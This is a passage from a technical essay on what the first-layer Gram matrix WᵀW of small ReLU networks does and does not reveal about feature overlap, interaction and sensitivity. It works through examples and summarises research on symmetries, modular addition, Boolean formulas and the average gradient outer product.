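Feature 2 has no effect while its magnitude is smaller than feature 1's, and it determines the second term once its magnitude is larger. If both features are positive, the mixed difference is minus the smaller of the two values, so the interaction grows with the inputs. Both units use both features, but their contributions to G₁₂ are 1 and −1, so G₁₂ is zero.

A network with one feature per unit can have the same G. If W is √2 times the identity, the function is √2·ReLU(x₁) + √2·ReLU(x₂), which has no interaction. Rotating this W by 45° gives the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), which are those of the first network in the other order. Here is the mixed difference at (1, 1) for several angles, with output weights of 1 throughout:

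| Rotation of W | G | Mixed difference at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 0 |
| 30° | the same | −0.71 |
| 45° | the same | −1 |
| 60° | the same | −0.71 |
| 90° | the same | 0 |

Cosines, capacities and eigenvalues all depend only on G here, so none of them can distinguish these five networks.

### The same function can have different overlaps

The ReLU has the property that ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for any positive c. We can therefore double the weights into the first unit, halve its output weight, and keep the function x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|):

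```
      W          output weights      G = WᵀW

   2    2             ½               5   3
   1   −1             1               3   5
```

The cosine between the columns has risen from 0 to 0.6. If we multiply the first row by c instead of 2, the cosine becomes (c² − 1)/(c² + 1), which is 0.8 for c = 3 and −0.6 for c = ½. By choosing c, we can give it any value between −1 and 1. This is possible because the two units' contributions to the overlap have opposite signs, so rescaling one unit can change the sign of their sum. If all the shared units' contributions had the same sign, rescaling could change the size of the overlap but not its sign. Rescaling can never create an overlap between features that share no unit.

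Units that have no effect on the output also contribute to G. If we add a third unit with row (3, 3) and an output weight of 0 to the original network, the function stays the same, but G now has 11 on its diagonal and 9 off it, a cosine of 0.82. An unused unit can also hide an overlap. In the rescaled network, adding a unit with row (√3, −√3) and an output weight of 0 changes G₁₂ from 3 to 0.

### Overlap without interaction

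Now suppose that the inputs are never negative, and that one ReLU unit receives x₁ and the other x₁ + x₂:

```
      W           G = WᵀW

   1    0          2   1
   1    1          1   1
```

The cosine is 0.71, but neither unit ever receives a negative sum, so each outputs its sum unchanged. For any output weights a₁ and a₂, the network computes (a₁ + a₂)x₁ + a₂x₂, which has no interaction between the features. A network with two outputs can recover both features exactly if the first output copies unit 1 and the second subtracts unit 1 from unit 2, which leaves x₂. If the network had only the second output, feature 1 would not affect the result, even though feature 1 has the longer column.

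Features can overlap without interacting even when inputs can be negative. For any number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so a network with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and output weights 1 and −1 computes x₁ + x₂ for inputs of either sign. This function is additive, even though every entry of G is 2 and the cosine between the two features' weight vectors is therefore 1, the highest possible value.

### Biases and later layers

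G is calculated from W alone, so it is blind to the biases. Return to the first network, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let both features lie between 0 and 1. Changing the bias on the second unit gives three different kinds of function:

| Bias on unit 2 | Output | Role of the features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ + max(x₁, x₂) | they interact |
| 1 | 2x₁ + 1 | feature 2 has no effect |
| −1 | x₁ + x₂ | they add |

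With a bias of 1, the second unit is always active, and its −x₂ term cancels the x₂ from the first unit. With a bias of −1, the second unit is never active. G is the same in all three cases, with 2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

The rule that interacting features must share a first-layer unit no longer holds when the network has a second hidden layer. For example, if the first layer copies each feature to its own unit, W and G are both the identity. A unit in the second layer can then compute ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), where h₁ and h₂ are the first-layer outputs. Its output is positive only if x₁ + x₂ is above 1, and its mixed difference at (1, 1) is 1. Features in separate first-layer blocks can therefore interact strongly in later layers. The digit-addition task of Filan and colleagues has this structure.

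The output may also have its own nonlinearity. Many classifiers turn their final sum into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If the sum is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the features are additive before this step. After it, the probabilities at the four points are 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50, so the mixed difference is −0.28. We therefore need to say which output we mean when we claim that two features don't interact.

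### Absolute values and output weights

We can prevent overlaps from cancelling by taking absolute values first. Let |W| be W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The (i, j) entry of |W|ᵀ|W| is Σₖ |Wₖᵢ||Wₖⱼ|, which is zero exactly when features i and j share no unit.

If this matrix is block-diagonal, each unit takes features from only one block, since a unit with features from two blocks would create a positive entry between them. We can then sort the units by block and write

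f(x) = f₁(features in block 1) + f₂(features in block 2) + … + c

For one hidden layer with a linear output, zero blocks in |W|ᵀ|W| guarantee an additive function, whatever the activation function, biases and output weights. In the first network, every entry of |W|ᵀ|W| is 2, so the guarantee correctly does not apply. With two hidden layers, we can replace |W| with the product of the two absolute weight matrices. A zero entry in the resulting Gram matrix then means that the two features reach no common unit in the second layer, so they cannot interact before any output nonlinearity.

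A positive off-diagonal entry in |W|ᵀ|W| proves only that two features share a unit. The network that computes x₁ + x₂ from two opposed units also has 2 in every entry of this matrix. Training rarely produces exact zeros, so the guarantee for zero entries seldom applies to an unpruned network.

Another repair deals with rescaling and unused units by weighting each unit's contribution by its squared output weight:

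Σₖ aₖ² rₖᵀrₖ

In the rescaled network, this multiplies the first unit's contribution by ¼, which undoes the doubling and restores the matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Units with an output weight of 0 no longer contribute. But the cancellation in the first network remains, and so does the contribution of a unit whose bias keeps it permanently off. Splitting the first unit into two copies with output weights of ½ each leaves the function unchanged but gives the weighted matrix an overlap of −0.5, because the squares of the two output weights add up to only ½.

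Small weights also limit how strong an interaction can be. Raising feature i from 0 to 1 shifts the sum into unit k by Wₖᵢ. A ReLU never moves against such a shift or by more than its size, so the unit's response lies between 0 and Wₖᵢ whatever the value of feature j. Two such responses can differ by at most |Wₖᵢ|. The same argument with the features swapped gives |Wₖⱼ|, and adding up the units gives

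|mixed difference at (1, 1)| ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| · min(|Wₖᵢ|, |Wₖⱼ|)

The right-hand side is the pairwise score of Tsang and colleagues for a single hidden layer, with the minimum as their "average" of the weights. Rescaling, unused units and copies do not change it. Because the score is an upper bound, a low score proves that the interaction is weak over this range, but a high score does not prove that it is strong. The score is 2 for the first network, whose mixed difference is −1, and also 2 for the opposed units that compute x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction.

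The score does well in practice, at least for networks trained with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Tsang and colleagues generated data from ten formulas with known interactions, trained networks with four hidden layers on it, and ranked all pairs of features by score. They measured the ranking by its AUC, the probability that an interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one. The average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a tree-based method that tests the definition of interaction more directly, and 0.72 for the classical analysis of variance.

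Some errors arose because the networks had learned to model a feature's separate effect through units that it shared with other features, which produced spurious interactions. Giving each feature its own small side network raised the AUC on one formula from 0.85 to 0.996. On another, it lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70, because the side networks approximated a real three-way interaction with three separate curves. The test compares the scores with the formulas behind the data, so it shows that the method is useful for discovering interactions in data, but it is less direct evidence about which interactions the trained networks contained.

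### How much of W does the function determine?

Reordering the units of a ReLU network, or rescaling them as above, never changes its function. For networks with one hidden layer, almost no other change to the weights preserves the function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) summarises earlier proofs that, apart from exceptional cases, two such networks of the same width compute the same function only if reordering and rescaling the units of one gives the other. In the exceptional cases, which *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) also covers, groups of units combine into a linear function, as the two opposed units did.

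This result depends on the folds in the function, which are the places where a unit switches on or off. Unit k does so where rₖ·x + bₖ = 0, and the gradient of f changes by aₖrₖ there. Anyone who knows the function can locate each fold and measure the change, which gives aₖrₖ up to its sign. The weighted matrix Σₖ aₖ² rₖᵀrₖ is the sum of the outer products of these changes, so the function determines it, as long as no two units have the same fold. The weighted matrix does not determine the function, since all five networks in the rotation table have the same weighted matrix but compute different functions.

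The weights can vary more without changing the function if the inputs can't be negative. Gegenfurtner and colleagues study this case because every layer after the first receives the non-negative outputs of a ReLU layer. Units with non-negative weights and biases are then always on and act linearly, so we can exchange them for others with the same combined effect. In the example with x₁ and x₁ + x₂ and two outputs, the two rows can be any non-negative vectors that aren't parallel, because we can adjust the output weights to compensate. The cosine between the columns can therefore be anything from 0 to just below 1 without changing the function. Linear units also allow a nonlinear unit to reverse its direction. Since ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t), the unit can be active on the other side of its fold if linear units supply the missing t.

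Deeper networks can have further symmetries. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. Other weight settings have additional, hidden symmetries. For example, a unit in the second layer with only negative weights and a negative bias is never active, so small changes to its weights don't change the network's function. If two units in successive layers are never active together, the weight between them has no effect either. In experiments with randomly initialised networks, the estimated probability of having no hidden symmetries fell towards 0 as depth increased, and rose towards 1 as the width and the number of inputs increased together.

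For networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that the function still generally determines a first-layer fold if a second-layer unit is active somewhere along it. Only folds that the second layer hides everywhere can move without changing the function. They also construct networks in which the function of each pair of successive layers determines that pair's weights, up to order and scale, but the function of the whole network does not determine the network's weights in this way. The depth may also be ambiguous. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of a network with one hidden layer and a network with two that compute the same function.

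### Linear networks and minimum norm

Without an activation function, G can vary much more while the function stays the same, and this variation can be described completely. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses networks of the form y = UWx, where U is the matrix of output weights. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W by QW and U by UQ⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, but G becomes WᵀQᵀQW. If W is square and invertible, a suitable Q can turn G into any symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Features never interact in a linear network, whatever pattern of blocks or overlaps G shows.

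Braun and colleagues compare hidden representations through the matrix XᵀGX, where the columns of X are the inputs. Its entries are the inner products between the hidden-layer responses to each pair of inputs, and it equals G if each input switches on a single feature with value 1. For a task that involved linking items to their places in a hierarchy, they found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. Networks with identical hidden representations can also compute different functions if their output weights differ.

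The freedom largely disappears if we ask for the smallest weights. Let M = UW be the map from inputs to outputs. Among all the solutions that fit the training data, those that minimise the sum of squared weights have a unique G, which satisfies

G² = MᵀM

For a network that copies two features to two outputs, M is the identity and so is G at minimum norm. The rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) from the earlier example can compute the same function, but the sum of squared weights, including the output weights, is then 6 instead of 4. At minimum norm, the function therefore determines G, but G measures how similar the features' effects on the outputs are, since the entries of MᵀM are the inner products of those effects. A network that computes the single output x₁ + x₂ has 0.71 in every entry of its minimum-norm G. The columns have a cosine of 1 because both features affect the output in the same way,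 even though they don't interact.

A penalty on squared weights has a similar effect in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output. Rescaling a unit preserves the product of |aₖ| and |rₖ|, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. If the penalty leaves out the biases, this fixes the scale of every unit, and G becomes

G = Σₖ |aₖ| rₖᵀrₖ / |rₖ|

where aₖ and rₖ on the right can be the weights at any scale. Splitting a unit into copies doesn't change this matrix either, so it is a better repair than weighting by aₖ². It can't detect cancelled overlaps, though. For the first network, it has 1.41 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, while the features interact as before.

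Braun and colleagues also asked what might push a network towards a representation that reflects its task. Robustness to noise in the weights can do this. The extra loss caused by such noise depends on the size of the hidden representations and of the output weights, and minimising this extra loss gives a unique XᵀGX. If the inputs never vary in some direction, however, the entries of G that belong to that direction remain free. Good performance on new data doesn't have this effect, because it depends only on the function. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't either, because that noise passes through the whole map M and affects the loss in the same way however the network divides M between its two layers.

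To test nonlinear networks, the team trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST digits. They changed the weights of one so that its responses to 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted class for every training image stayed the same. They changed other networks in ways that preserve the function exactly, such as rescaling units, copying them and adding unused ones. These changes did not affect the test error, but when the team added noise to the weights, the error rose faster than in the original networks. It rose less with copied units than with the other changes, because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out.

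The elephant examples show which solutions exist, but ordinary training may never reach them. The original MNIST network, trained from small initial weights, had a representation that followed the digit classes. G is therefore probably more informative for networks trained with small initial weights or a weight penalty than the full range of possible solutions suggests.

### Does internal organisation matter if the outputs agree?

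*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network's internal organisation matters a great deal even when its outputs are right, because it affects what the network can easily become when its weights change. The paper uses networks that each draw a single picture. The inputs are a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, its distance from the centre and a constant, and the outputs are the pixel's colour. Each hidden unit's response over all pixels is also a picture, so a reader can see how the network builds up the image.

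Some of these networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights and connections of the networks that generated the chosen pictures. Kumar and colleagues converted the networks for three pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, into a standard layered form. For each picture, they then trained the same architecture from random weights to reproduce it, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The trained networks' pictures looked the same as the originals. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, while the trained network assembled the two halves from irregular patches.

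In a weight sweep, the researchers vary one weight and watch how the picture changes. In the evolved skull network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps in the trained copies usually distorted the whole picture, and a weight that changed the size of the apple also changed its stem. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a "fractured entangled representation", fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places, and entangled because things that should vary independently change together.

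The network x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|) is fractured in this sense. Replacing x₂ by −x₂ doesn't change the output, but neither unit has this symmetry on its own, because the replacement swaps the two units' values. If we raise the weight from feature 2 to unit 1 from 1 to 1.5, the output at (0, 1) rises to 1.5 while the output at (0, −1) stays at 1. If an earlier unit computed |x₂| and the two units received x₁ + |x₂| and x₁ − |x₂|, the function would be the same, but changing the weight from |x₂| to either unit would affect the outputs at x₂ and −x₂ equally.

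Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was well organised along directions that don't line up with individual units. They redrew the skull copy's hidden layers along their principal components, the directions in which the responses vary most, and found only slightly more order. They also swept columns of weights in random directions, which gives no special role to single units, and the contrast between the evolved and trained networks remained. Copies with only ReLU units were disorganised too, so the unusual mixture of activation functions in the evolved networks doesn't explain the disorder.

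The experiments are good evidence that networks with nearly identical outputs can respond very differently to changes in their weights. They are much weaker evidence of how common the difference is or what causes it. The comparison covers three pictures, and the researchers judged the sweeps by eye. They chose the printed sweeps to show each network "in their best light" while remaining representative, but they also published the full set. The test also favours the evolved networks. Picbreeder's visitors chose among 15 altered pictures at a time, so a network whose alterations looked appealing was more likely to have descendants. The copies' training did not reward appealing alterations. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) makes a similar point about what the site selects for.

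Gradient descent itself may not cause the fracture. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a fixed target picture instead of human choices, produced more bloated networks than the originals. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to this kind of task, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. The evidence of fracture in large language models is indirect and consists mainly of inconsistent answers to similar questions, often from a few trials. Kumar and colleagues describe it as suggestive.

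Later work has begun to test whether organisation affects learning. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network to reconstruct the first network's hidden responses, and reward the first for making this easy. With this reward, a network trained on the butterfly had visibly more regular hidden patterns. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 with the reward reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone, comparing medians over eight runs. This suggests that regular hidden responses help a network generalise, although the reward may help in other ways too.

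None of these experiments measures the first-layer Gram matrix. In them, "entangled" describes what happens to the output when a weight changes, rather than overlap, unit sharing or interaction. Interaction concerns what happens when the inputs change. For example, the evolved apple network and its copy draw the same picture, so their inputs interact in the same way, but only in the evolved network can one weight move the stem without changing the rest of the apple.

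## What if the features are not the input coordinates?

Row i and column i of G correspond to input i, and we have so far treated each input as a feature. This is reasonable for spreadsheet columns but less so for the pixels in a photograph, where anything of interest is a pattern across many pixels. If the features are combinations of inputs, G can be diffuse even though the network keeps the features separate, or block-diagonal even though it mixes them.

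### Changing the coordinates

Suppose we describe the input by new coordinates z, with x = Uz. Column j of the matrix U is the input pattern that corresponds to one unit of the jth new coordinate. The weighted sums are Wx = (WU)z, so WU is the first-layer weight matrix in the new coordinates, and its Gram matrix is

(WU)ᵀ(WU) = UᵀGU

For example, we can replace two inputs by their sum and their difference, each divided by √2:

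```
     G              U              UᵀGU

   5   3      0.71   0.71         8   0
   3   5      0.71  −0.71         0   2
```

The cosine falls from 0.6 to 0, although the network is the same. G is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors, and rotating to them always makes it diagonal. Finding coordinates in which G is diagonal is therefore no evidence that the network uses them. It is better to choose coordinates based on something other than G, such as the structure of the task, and then check whether each row of WU has only a few non-zero entries. If G is a multiple of the identity, every rotation leaves it unchanged, so it can't help in choosing coordinates.

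G also depends on the units of the inputs. If we record a length in centimetres instead of metres, its values grow by a factor of 100, so we have to divide its weights by 100 to keep the function the same. This divides the off-diagonal entries in its row and column of G by 100, and its diagonal entry by 10,000. Zeros and cosines don't change, so the blocks stay the same, but capacities can change. For example, if G has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the first input has a capacity of 4/5. Halving that input's weights changes the rows to (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which lowers its capacity to 1/2. Column lengths and capacities are therefore comparable only between inputs on similar scales. A network trained from scratch on the rescaled data may also differ in other ways, since its starting weights and any weight penalty don't adjust to the new units.

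Correlated inputs affect the unit Gram matrix K = WWᵀ. If the inputs have covariance matrix Σ, the units' weighted sums have covariance WΣWᵀ, which equals K in general only if Σ is the identity. Here are two networks whose inputs have variance one and a correlation of 0.8:

| Rows of W | G₁₂ | K₁₂ | Covariance of the two weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

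In the first network, the inputs don't overlap, but the units' sums are strongly correlated. In the second network, the overlap between inputs removes the correlation. Choosing U = Σ^½ builds the covariance into the feature Gram matrix, which becomes Σ^½GΣ^½, and makes the new coordinates uncorrelated with variance one. This doesn't identify the features either, because any rotation of those coordinates is also uncorrelated.

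### Modular addition

In modular addition, the network receives two operands, a and b, which are numbers between 0 and p − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 5, for instance, 3 + 4 gives 2. The usual encoding is one-hot, so each operand has p inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. G is then a 2p × 2p matrix, with a p × p part for each operand and a cross part that links the two.

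*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for weights that solve the task with squared units. Unit k has a frequency ωₖ and two phases, φₖ and ψₖ:

- weight from the input for a: cos(2πωₖa/p + φₖ)
- weight from the input for b: cos(2πωₖb/p + ψₖ)
- weight to the output for c: cos(2πωₖc/p + φₖ + ψₖ)

The phases φₖ and ψₖ are random, and the output phase is their sum.

For two values a and a′ of the first operand, the entry of G is

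½ Σₖ cos(2πωₖ(a − a′)/p) + ½ Σₖ cos(2πωₖ(a + a′)/p + 2φₖ)

If the phases at each frequency are evenly spread around the circle, the second sum cancels. The first sum depends only on a − a′, so this part of G is circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Its entries are generally all nonzero, so it is a single dense block.

With p = 5 and only frequency 1, the cosines in the first row are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. These match the values for the pentagon in the toy autoencoder because the weights place the five numbers at the corners of a pentagon. If the network uses frequencies 1 and 2 equally, every off-diagonal cosine is −0.25. In general, equal use of all (p − 1)/2 frequencies makes every off-diagonal cosine −1/(p − 1), or about −0.017 for p = 61. The block is still dense but would look almost diagonal on a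 plot.

The Fourier transform replaces the p inputs of an operand with a constant pattern and, for each frequency, a cosine pattern and a sine pattern. In these coordinates, the operand's part of G is diagonal. If nω units have frequency ω, the diagonal entry is nωp/4 for each of the two patterns of that frequency and 0 for the constant pattern. WU provides stronger evidence here because each unit takes input from only four coordinates, the cosine and sine patterns of its own frequency for each operand. Different frequencies therefore share no units, and each output is a sum with one part per frequency.

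The cross part of G is different. Its entry for a and b is

½ Σₖ cos(2πωₖ(a − b)/p + φₖ − ψₖ) + ½ Σₖ cos(2πωₖ(a + b)/p + φₖ + ψₖ)

Both sums contain phases, so they cancel if φₖ and ψₖ are independent and evenly spread. G then has two blocks, one for each operand. Every unit still takes input from both operands, and the answer depends on both, so it would be wrong to conclude from the blocks that the network processes the operands separately.

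The output weights explain the discrepancy. Squaring a unit's weighted sum produces twice the product of its weights from a and b, and the network multiplies this by the weight to output c. Expanding the product of the three cosines gives

½ Σₖ cos(2πωₖ(a + b − c)/p) + terms that still contain phases

In the first sum, the output phase cancels φₖ and ψₖ, so the sum is largest when c is the correct answer. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) derives the same sum and shows that the other terms vanish as the number of units grows. The part of the output that identifies the answer is therefore entirely an interaction between the operands. G doesn't include the output weights, so the contributions to G from different units keep their phases and cancel each other.

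These weights are a convenient construction, but they also have some theoretical support. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates an earlier theorem about the network with the largest margin, which is the gap between the correct output and the highest wrong one for weights of a given overall size. If such a network has at least 4(p − 1) squared units, each unit has sinusoidal weights of a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its input phases, and the network uses every frequency. However, the theorem as stated doesn't require the two input phases to be independent, and the cross part of G depends on whether they are.

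### Modular addition in trained networks

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained networks with 1,024 squared units on arithmetic modulo 61, using half of all pairs for training, and plotted the resulting WᵀW. They also studied kernel machines, a different kind of model, in which a matrix built from the output's gradients plays a similar role. For addition and subtraction, they describe the kernel machines' matrices as having the form

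```
   A   Cᵀ
   C   A
```

A has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else, and C is circulant but not constant. WᵀW in the networks reportedly has a similar block-circulant structure.

A has the form expected if the idealised network uses all frequencies equally, but the idealised cross part is zero and C is not. Limited width explains part of the difference. With 1,024 units and random phases, a typical cosine in the cross part would be about 1/√1,024, or 0.03, which is larger than the 0.017 within an operand. But random phases would make the two sums in the formula for the cross part similar in size. One sum is constant along the diagonals and the other along the anti-diagonals. Mallinar and colleagues call either pattern "circulant". If the stripes in C run in only one direction, the phases in the trained network are probably not fully independent.

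It is hard to say how strong the cross part is, because the score that Mallinar and colleagues use measures only how regular it is. They divide the variation of its entries along each diagonal by the sum of its squared entries, so a faint cross part can score as well as a strong one. A score of zero means that the entries are constant along each diagonal. In the networks, the score began to fall toward zero while performance on unseen pairs was still poor, though the fall began later for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division.

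For multiplication, the matrices had no obvious pattern until the team reordered the inputs. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of a single number, called a generator, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so 4 × 3 becomes 2² × 2³ = 2⁵, which is 2. Ordering the inputs by exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition, and the circulant stripes appear. Someone who didn't know this would probably call the original matrix diffuse. Mallinar and colleagues warn that structure in other tasks may be harder to find because we lack a similar mathematical insight.

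The choice of coordinates can also affect training. When the team multiplied the one-hot inputs by a matrix with random circulant blocks, networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the pairs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs (passes through the training data). Networks with ordinary one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000. A single frequency is in principle enough for the task and would give G a rank of only 4, but the trained networks' matrices were not low-rank.

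### Boolean formulas

In modular addition the features are linear combinations of the inputs, so a suitable U can separate them. This isn't possible if the features are logical combinations, because "x₁ and x₂" is not a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small ReLU networks on Boolean formulas. One had 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 hidden units and a single output. Its formula joined eight clauses with "or", and each clause was the "and" of two inputs, such as "x₃ and x₁₁". Each input appeared in exactly one clause.

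Adler and colleagues call the network's learned scheme "feature channel coding." Each clause has a code, a set of units that take positive weights from both of the clause's inputs. The code for "x₃ and x₁₁" consists of units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for "x₉ and x₁₃" of units 0, 6, 8 and 14. These units have negative biases, so they respond mainly when both inputs of a clause are true. A unit can belong to several codes (unit 4 responds to four clauses), but two codes share only some of their units, so the combined response still identifies the clause.

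These codes are in units with positive output weights. In units with negative output weights, the two inputs of a clause usually have weights of opposite signs, so the unit responds when only one of the two is true and counts as evidence against the formula. In G, the first kind of unit adds to the overlap between the two inputs and the second kind subtracts from it, so the overlaps that reveal the clauses can partly cancel.

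To recover the formula, Adler and colleagues therefore took the absolute values of all the weights and matched each input with the one whose column was most strongly correlated with its own. They tested this on ten random formulas for each of several network and training-set sizes. When the network had enough training data to reach a low error, the method found nearly all the pairs. It relies on each clause having two inputs, and it recovers only which inputs belong together, not what the network computes from them.

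The clauses shared units even though eight of the 16 units would have been enough to give each clause its own. The incidental polysemanticity described by Lecomte and colleagues also occurs when there are enough units. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that solutions with overlapping codes far outnumber those with separate codes, so training is more likely to reach an overlapping one.

As formulas get longer, the network eventually runs out of weights for codes. With four inputs per clause and 32 inputs in total, errors on the training data began to build up when there were as many clauses as hidden units, in networks with 16, 32 and 64 units. The team explains this by counting weights. About half the units have positive output weights, and about half the weights into those units are positive, which leaves about mn/4 weights for codes. Each unit in a clause's code uses four of them, so k clauses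 get about mn/(16k) units each. For 32 inputs, 32 units and 32 clauses that is two, and errors appeared once the average fell below roughly 1.5 to 2. G has no corresponding limit, since it is a 32 × 32 matrix however many clauses the formula has.

The features may also differ from those in the formula as written. For formulas that join "or" clauses with "and", Adler and colleagues expected the hidden units to compute the "or" clauses. Instead, the units detected clauses in which both inputs were false, and their negative output weights made each detection count as evidence that the formula was false. This is logically equivalent to computing the "or" clauses.

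A larger network, with 128 inputs in a row and 128 hidden units, had to decide whether any four consecutive inputs were on. Its features are the possible positions of such a run, and on average about 13 units coded for each position. Adler and colleagues used these codes to build a simple decoder. It found the exact set of positions for 83 per cent of test inputs, averaged over 50 training runs, although the network had learned only to answer yes or no.

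They also plotted the correlations between all pairs of first-layer columns, which are cosines computed after subtracting each column's mean. Neighbouring inputs were correlated, as expected, but regular bands also extended across the whole matrix, including pairs of inputs that were far apart. In every training example, all the active inputs lay within eight consecutive positions, so the task did not require linking distant inputs. The team's "best guess" is that when one run of four positive weights ends on a unit, the next run tends to start on a different unit. Each unit would then alternate between stretches where it is more and less likely to code for a run, and the correlation between two columns would depend mainly on the distance between their inputs. The alternation would have to be very regular for the bands to persist over 128 inputs. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the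 bands show that a clear pattern in the overlaps need not correspond to any feature of the task.

If the network receives its inputs through a known mixing matrix, a change of basis can at least recover the codes. Adler and colleagues passed the 16 inputs through a fixed embedding C₀ before the first layer. C₀ was a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal, in one case and a random matrix in another. The trained weights W₁ looked random, but W₁C₀ showed the usual codes. C₀ corresponds to U here, so the Gram matrix for the original inputs is C₀ᵀGC₀.

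### Half-lines in the plane

A feature can be nonlinear even when it depends on a single input. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) studies small ReLU networks that classify points (x, y), with coordinates between −3 and 3, by quadrant. The useful features are x > 0, x < 0, y > 0 and y < 0. G has only two rows, one for x and one for y, so it has no separate entries for the four features.

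Bleher built two of the networks by hand. All their first-layer biases are zero.

| First-layer rows | G | G after a 45° rotation of the inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) | 2 on the diagonal, 0 off it | the same | 100% |
| (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 3 on the diagonal, 1 off it | 4 and 2 on the diagonal, 0 off it | 86.6% |

In the first network, each unit detects one half-line. G is diagonal, which shows that x and y have orthogonal columns, but it can't show that x > 0 and x < 0 activate different units. A single unit with weights (√2, 0) and a bias of 5 would also contribute 2 to the entry for x. That unit is always on for these inputs, so it responds to both half-lines.

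Splitting x into its positive and negative parts, x⁺ = max(x, 0) and x⁻ = max(−x, 0), doesn't help. Since x = x⁺ − x⁻, the column for x⁻ is minus the column for x⁺, and their cosine is −1 in any network that uses x. The activation function separates positive from negative x. In Bleher's first network, x = 2 and x = −2 (with y = 0) activate different units, so the hidden responses after the ReLU are orthogonal even though the weight columns are opposite.

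In the second network, every unit responds to a combination of x and y, and the inputs have a cosine of 1/3. If we rotate the coordinates by 45°, each of its units depends on only one coordinate, while every unit of the first network depends on both. Bleher points out that the two networks would then exchange roles, so which one has single-feature units depends on the features we choose. The rotation changes G in the second network but not in the first, where G is a multiple of the identity and is therefore unchanged by any rotation.

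Bleher also trained one network of each size, reaching 99.7 per cent accuracy with four first-layer units and 99.9 per cent with three. In the four-unit network, two units each depended mainly on one coordinate and the other two mixed both, although there were enough units for each to handle one half-line. In the three-unit network, two units each depended mainly on one coordinate and the third mixed both. The handmade three-unit network reached only 86.6 per cent, so its errors came from its particular weights and not from having only three units.

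## Does the matrix show what the output is sensitive to?

Because G leaves out the output weights, a feature with a long column in W can still have little effect on the output. We can measure that effect directly by differentiating the output with respect to the inputs and averaging over data. Much of the theoretical interest in WᵀW comes from a conjecture that training makes it agree with this measurement.

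### The average gradient outer product

The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slopes of the output at x, one for each feature. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is the average over inputs of the gradient's outer product with itself:

AGOP = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ]

This is an n × n matrix, like G. Its ith diagonal entry is the average squared slope in feature i, and its (i, j) entry is the average product of the slopes in features i and j. If a network has several outputs, we add their matrices.

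With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the AGOP has a simple formula. An active unit passes on any small change in its weighted sum, and an inactive unit passes on nothing. Let dₖ(x) be 1 if unit k is active at x and 0 if it isn't, and let A be the diagonal matrix of output weights. Then

∇f(x) = a₁d₁(x)r₁ᵀ + … + aₘdₘ(x)rₘᵀ = WᵀAd(x)

In the outer product of this gradient with itself, only d(x)d(x)ᵀ depends on the input. Its average is the matrix C, whose entry Cₖₗ is the probability that units k and l are active together. So

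AGOP = WᵀACAW

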